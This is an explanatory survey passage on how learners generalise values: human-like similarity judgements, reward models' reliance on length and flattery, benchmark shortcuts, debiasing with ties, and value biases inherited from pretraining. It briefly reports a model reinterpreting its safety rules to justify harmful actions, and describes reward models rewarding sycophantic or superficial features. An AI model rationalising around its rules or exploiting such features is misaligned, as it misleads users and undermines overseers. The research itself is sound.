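Every learner that extends values to new cases relies on some measure of similarity. For example, a robot penalised for stealing sweets should infer that it shouldn't steal other things either, without first trying it. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether a machine learns values better if it judges similarity as people do.

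In the simplest case they analyse, a learner knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions and predicts the score of a third:

prediction = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here c is the similarity of the new action to each known action, and d is the similarity of the known actions to each other, where an action's similarity to itself is 1. Suppose stealing sweets scores −2, lying to a friend scores −1, and d is 0.5. If people would rate the similarity of stealing a bicycle to each of these as 0.6, a learner using those ratings predicts −1.2. A learner that compares only the wording might rate both similarities as 0.1 and predict −0.2, which makes the theft seem almost harmless. The error grows in proportion to the disagreement about c. Wynn and colleagues also conclude that disagreements about how new actions resemble old ones do more damage than disagreements about how the old ones resemble each other.

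One study tested how inferred values extend to new cases using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, loyalty and difficulty. A simple learning program then made 1,000 choices, each from a few actions in a set of 25, with the average human rating as its reward. It used similarity judgements from one of several language models to generalise from one action to another. Afterwards, it had to choose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

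On nine of the ten scales, programs with more human-like similarity judgements made better choices among the untried actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality and 0.23 for enjoyability. As the theory predicts, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.50 when Wynn and colleagues counted only the similarities between tried and untried actions. They found no reliable benefit for difficulty, and suspect this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

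The evidence is mixed on whether programs learn more safely when they judge similarity more as people do. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like judgements made slightly more bad choices while learning.

A control experiment shows that the right similarity measure depends on the task. When the reward was the length of the description, a program that measured similarity by length averaged 80 points per choice, and one that used human similarity judgements averaged 70. When the reward was morality, the length-based program averaged 44 points and made 594 bad choices out of 1,000, while the one using human judgements averaged 80 and made 38.

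These results imply that a learner needs a prior about concepts, and by 2024 language models already had much of it. When Wynn and colleagues gave nine chatbots the task in words, most made fewer than one bad choice on average, so the task is now too easy to tell good models apart. The ratings were averaged over English speakers in the United States, so they leave out the differences between people. A learner with human-like concepts also cannot tell from those concepts alone which actions are good, because the similarities between the actions would stay the same if every rating changed sign.

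### Superficial features in reward models

The models in the Deep Value Benchmark were given at most 40 choices. *Reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, learn from many thousands and still pick up superficial features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five that they rely on too heavily: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. It traces this reliance to the models' training data. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models' scores also depend on whether an answer's style resembles that of particular language models. The correlations are weak, averaging about 0.1, but reach 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

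A benchmark can fail to reveal the problem if it contains the same features. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such features in RewardBench2, a set of human preferences for testing reward models. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted an answer's label perfectly, so a model could do well on them by recognising apologies. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models did little better than guessing on the hard questions in RM-Bench, another benchmark, which controls for style.

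A preference for simplicity makes this worse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified neural network learns a misleading feature faster than the right one if the misleading feature is strong and common enough. The length of an answer is a much simpler feature than its truth, and in most data the two are often correlated.

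Real comparisons sometimes separate quality from length. If the longer answer is also the better one in 80% of comparisons, the other 20% show whether raters favour quality or length. But if the raters are swayed by length, the model will learn from those comparisons to prefer length, and more data will only reinforce that preference.

Developers can correct for a feature once they have decided that it is superficial. One method trains the reward model on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in that feature. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for every hundred words, so that a 300-word answer scores 1 point higher than an equally good 100-word answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that raters will prefer the longer answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 73%. The correct figure for a tie is 50%, so training reduces the weight on length.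 *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) refines the method by choosing the ties that do most to reduce reliance on such features, though somebody still has to judge that the two answers are equally good.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a reward model for length may make it rely more on other features, such as agreement with the user or a confident tone. It also cites evidence that two common length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. Length is superficial when the question is who the South African president is, but someone following a recipe needs all the steps. To tell when length matters, a learner needs information about what people want from an answer.

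In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner can identify the factors behind the intended preferences from data, without being told which factors are misleading. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof assumes a particular account of how the intended and misleading factors produce the data. That assumption functions as a normative one, since it determines which factors count as intended.

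### Values that come from earlier training

Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model further on human comparisons of responses. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. One built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

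Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any training on preferences. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference appeared again and persisted. This is probably because comparisons between ordinary answers seldom show whether raters put freedom above love, so the reward model keeps its prior.

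Developers can also set this prior deliberately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on identical data expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The copies differed only in the documents they had trained on beforehand, which explained these preferences by a concern for affordability for one copy and by a fondness for American things for the other. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

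The models in this experiment acquired their own values rather than inferring someone else's. But an observer of a person who buys cream cheese faces the same ambiguity, and how that preference extends to new cases also depends on the reasons behind it. Li and colleagues found something similar with safety rules. One model reinterpreted its rules to justify harmful actions at a rate of 20%. Training on the reasons for five rules reduced that rate to 2%, while training on a longer list of detailed rules reduced it only to 12%.

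Other researchers write the prior down as a list. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with names for the values that matter in a given setting. Their program then learns what each value means there, as a reward function Rᵢ, and how much weight wᵢ each person gives it:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

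The weights can differ from person to person, and a developer can inspect them more easily than a single learned score. In a simulation of drivers choosing routes, the weights were difficult to learn because different values tended to favour the same roads. If the safest road is usually also the fastest, a driver's choices reveal little about whether she cares about safety or speed. If she chooses the road for its view, a learner whose list of values contains only safety and speed cannot infer that.
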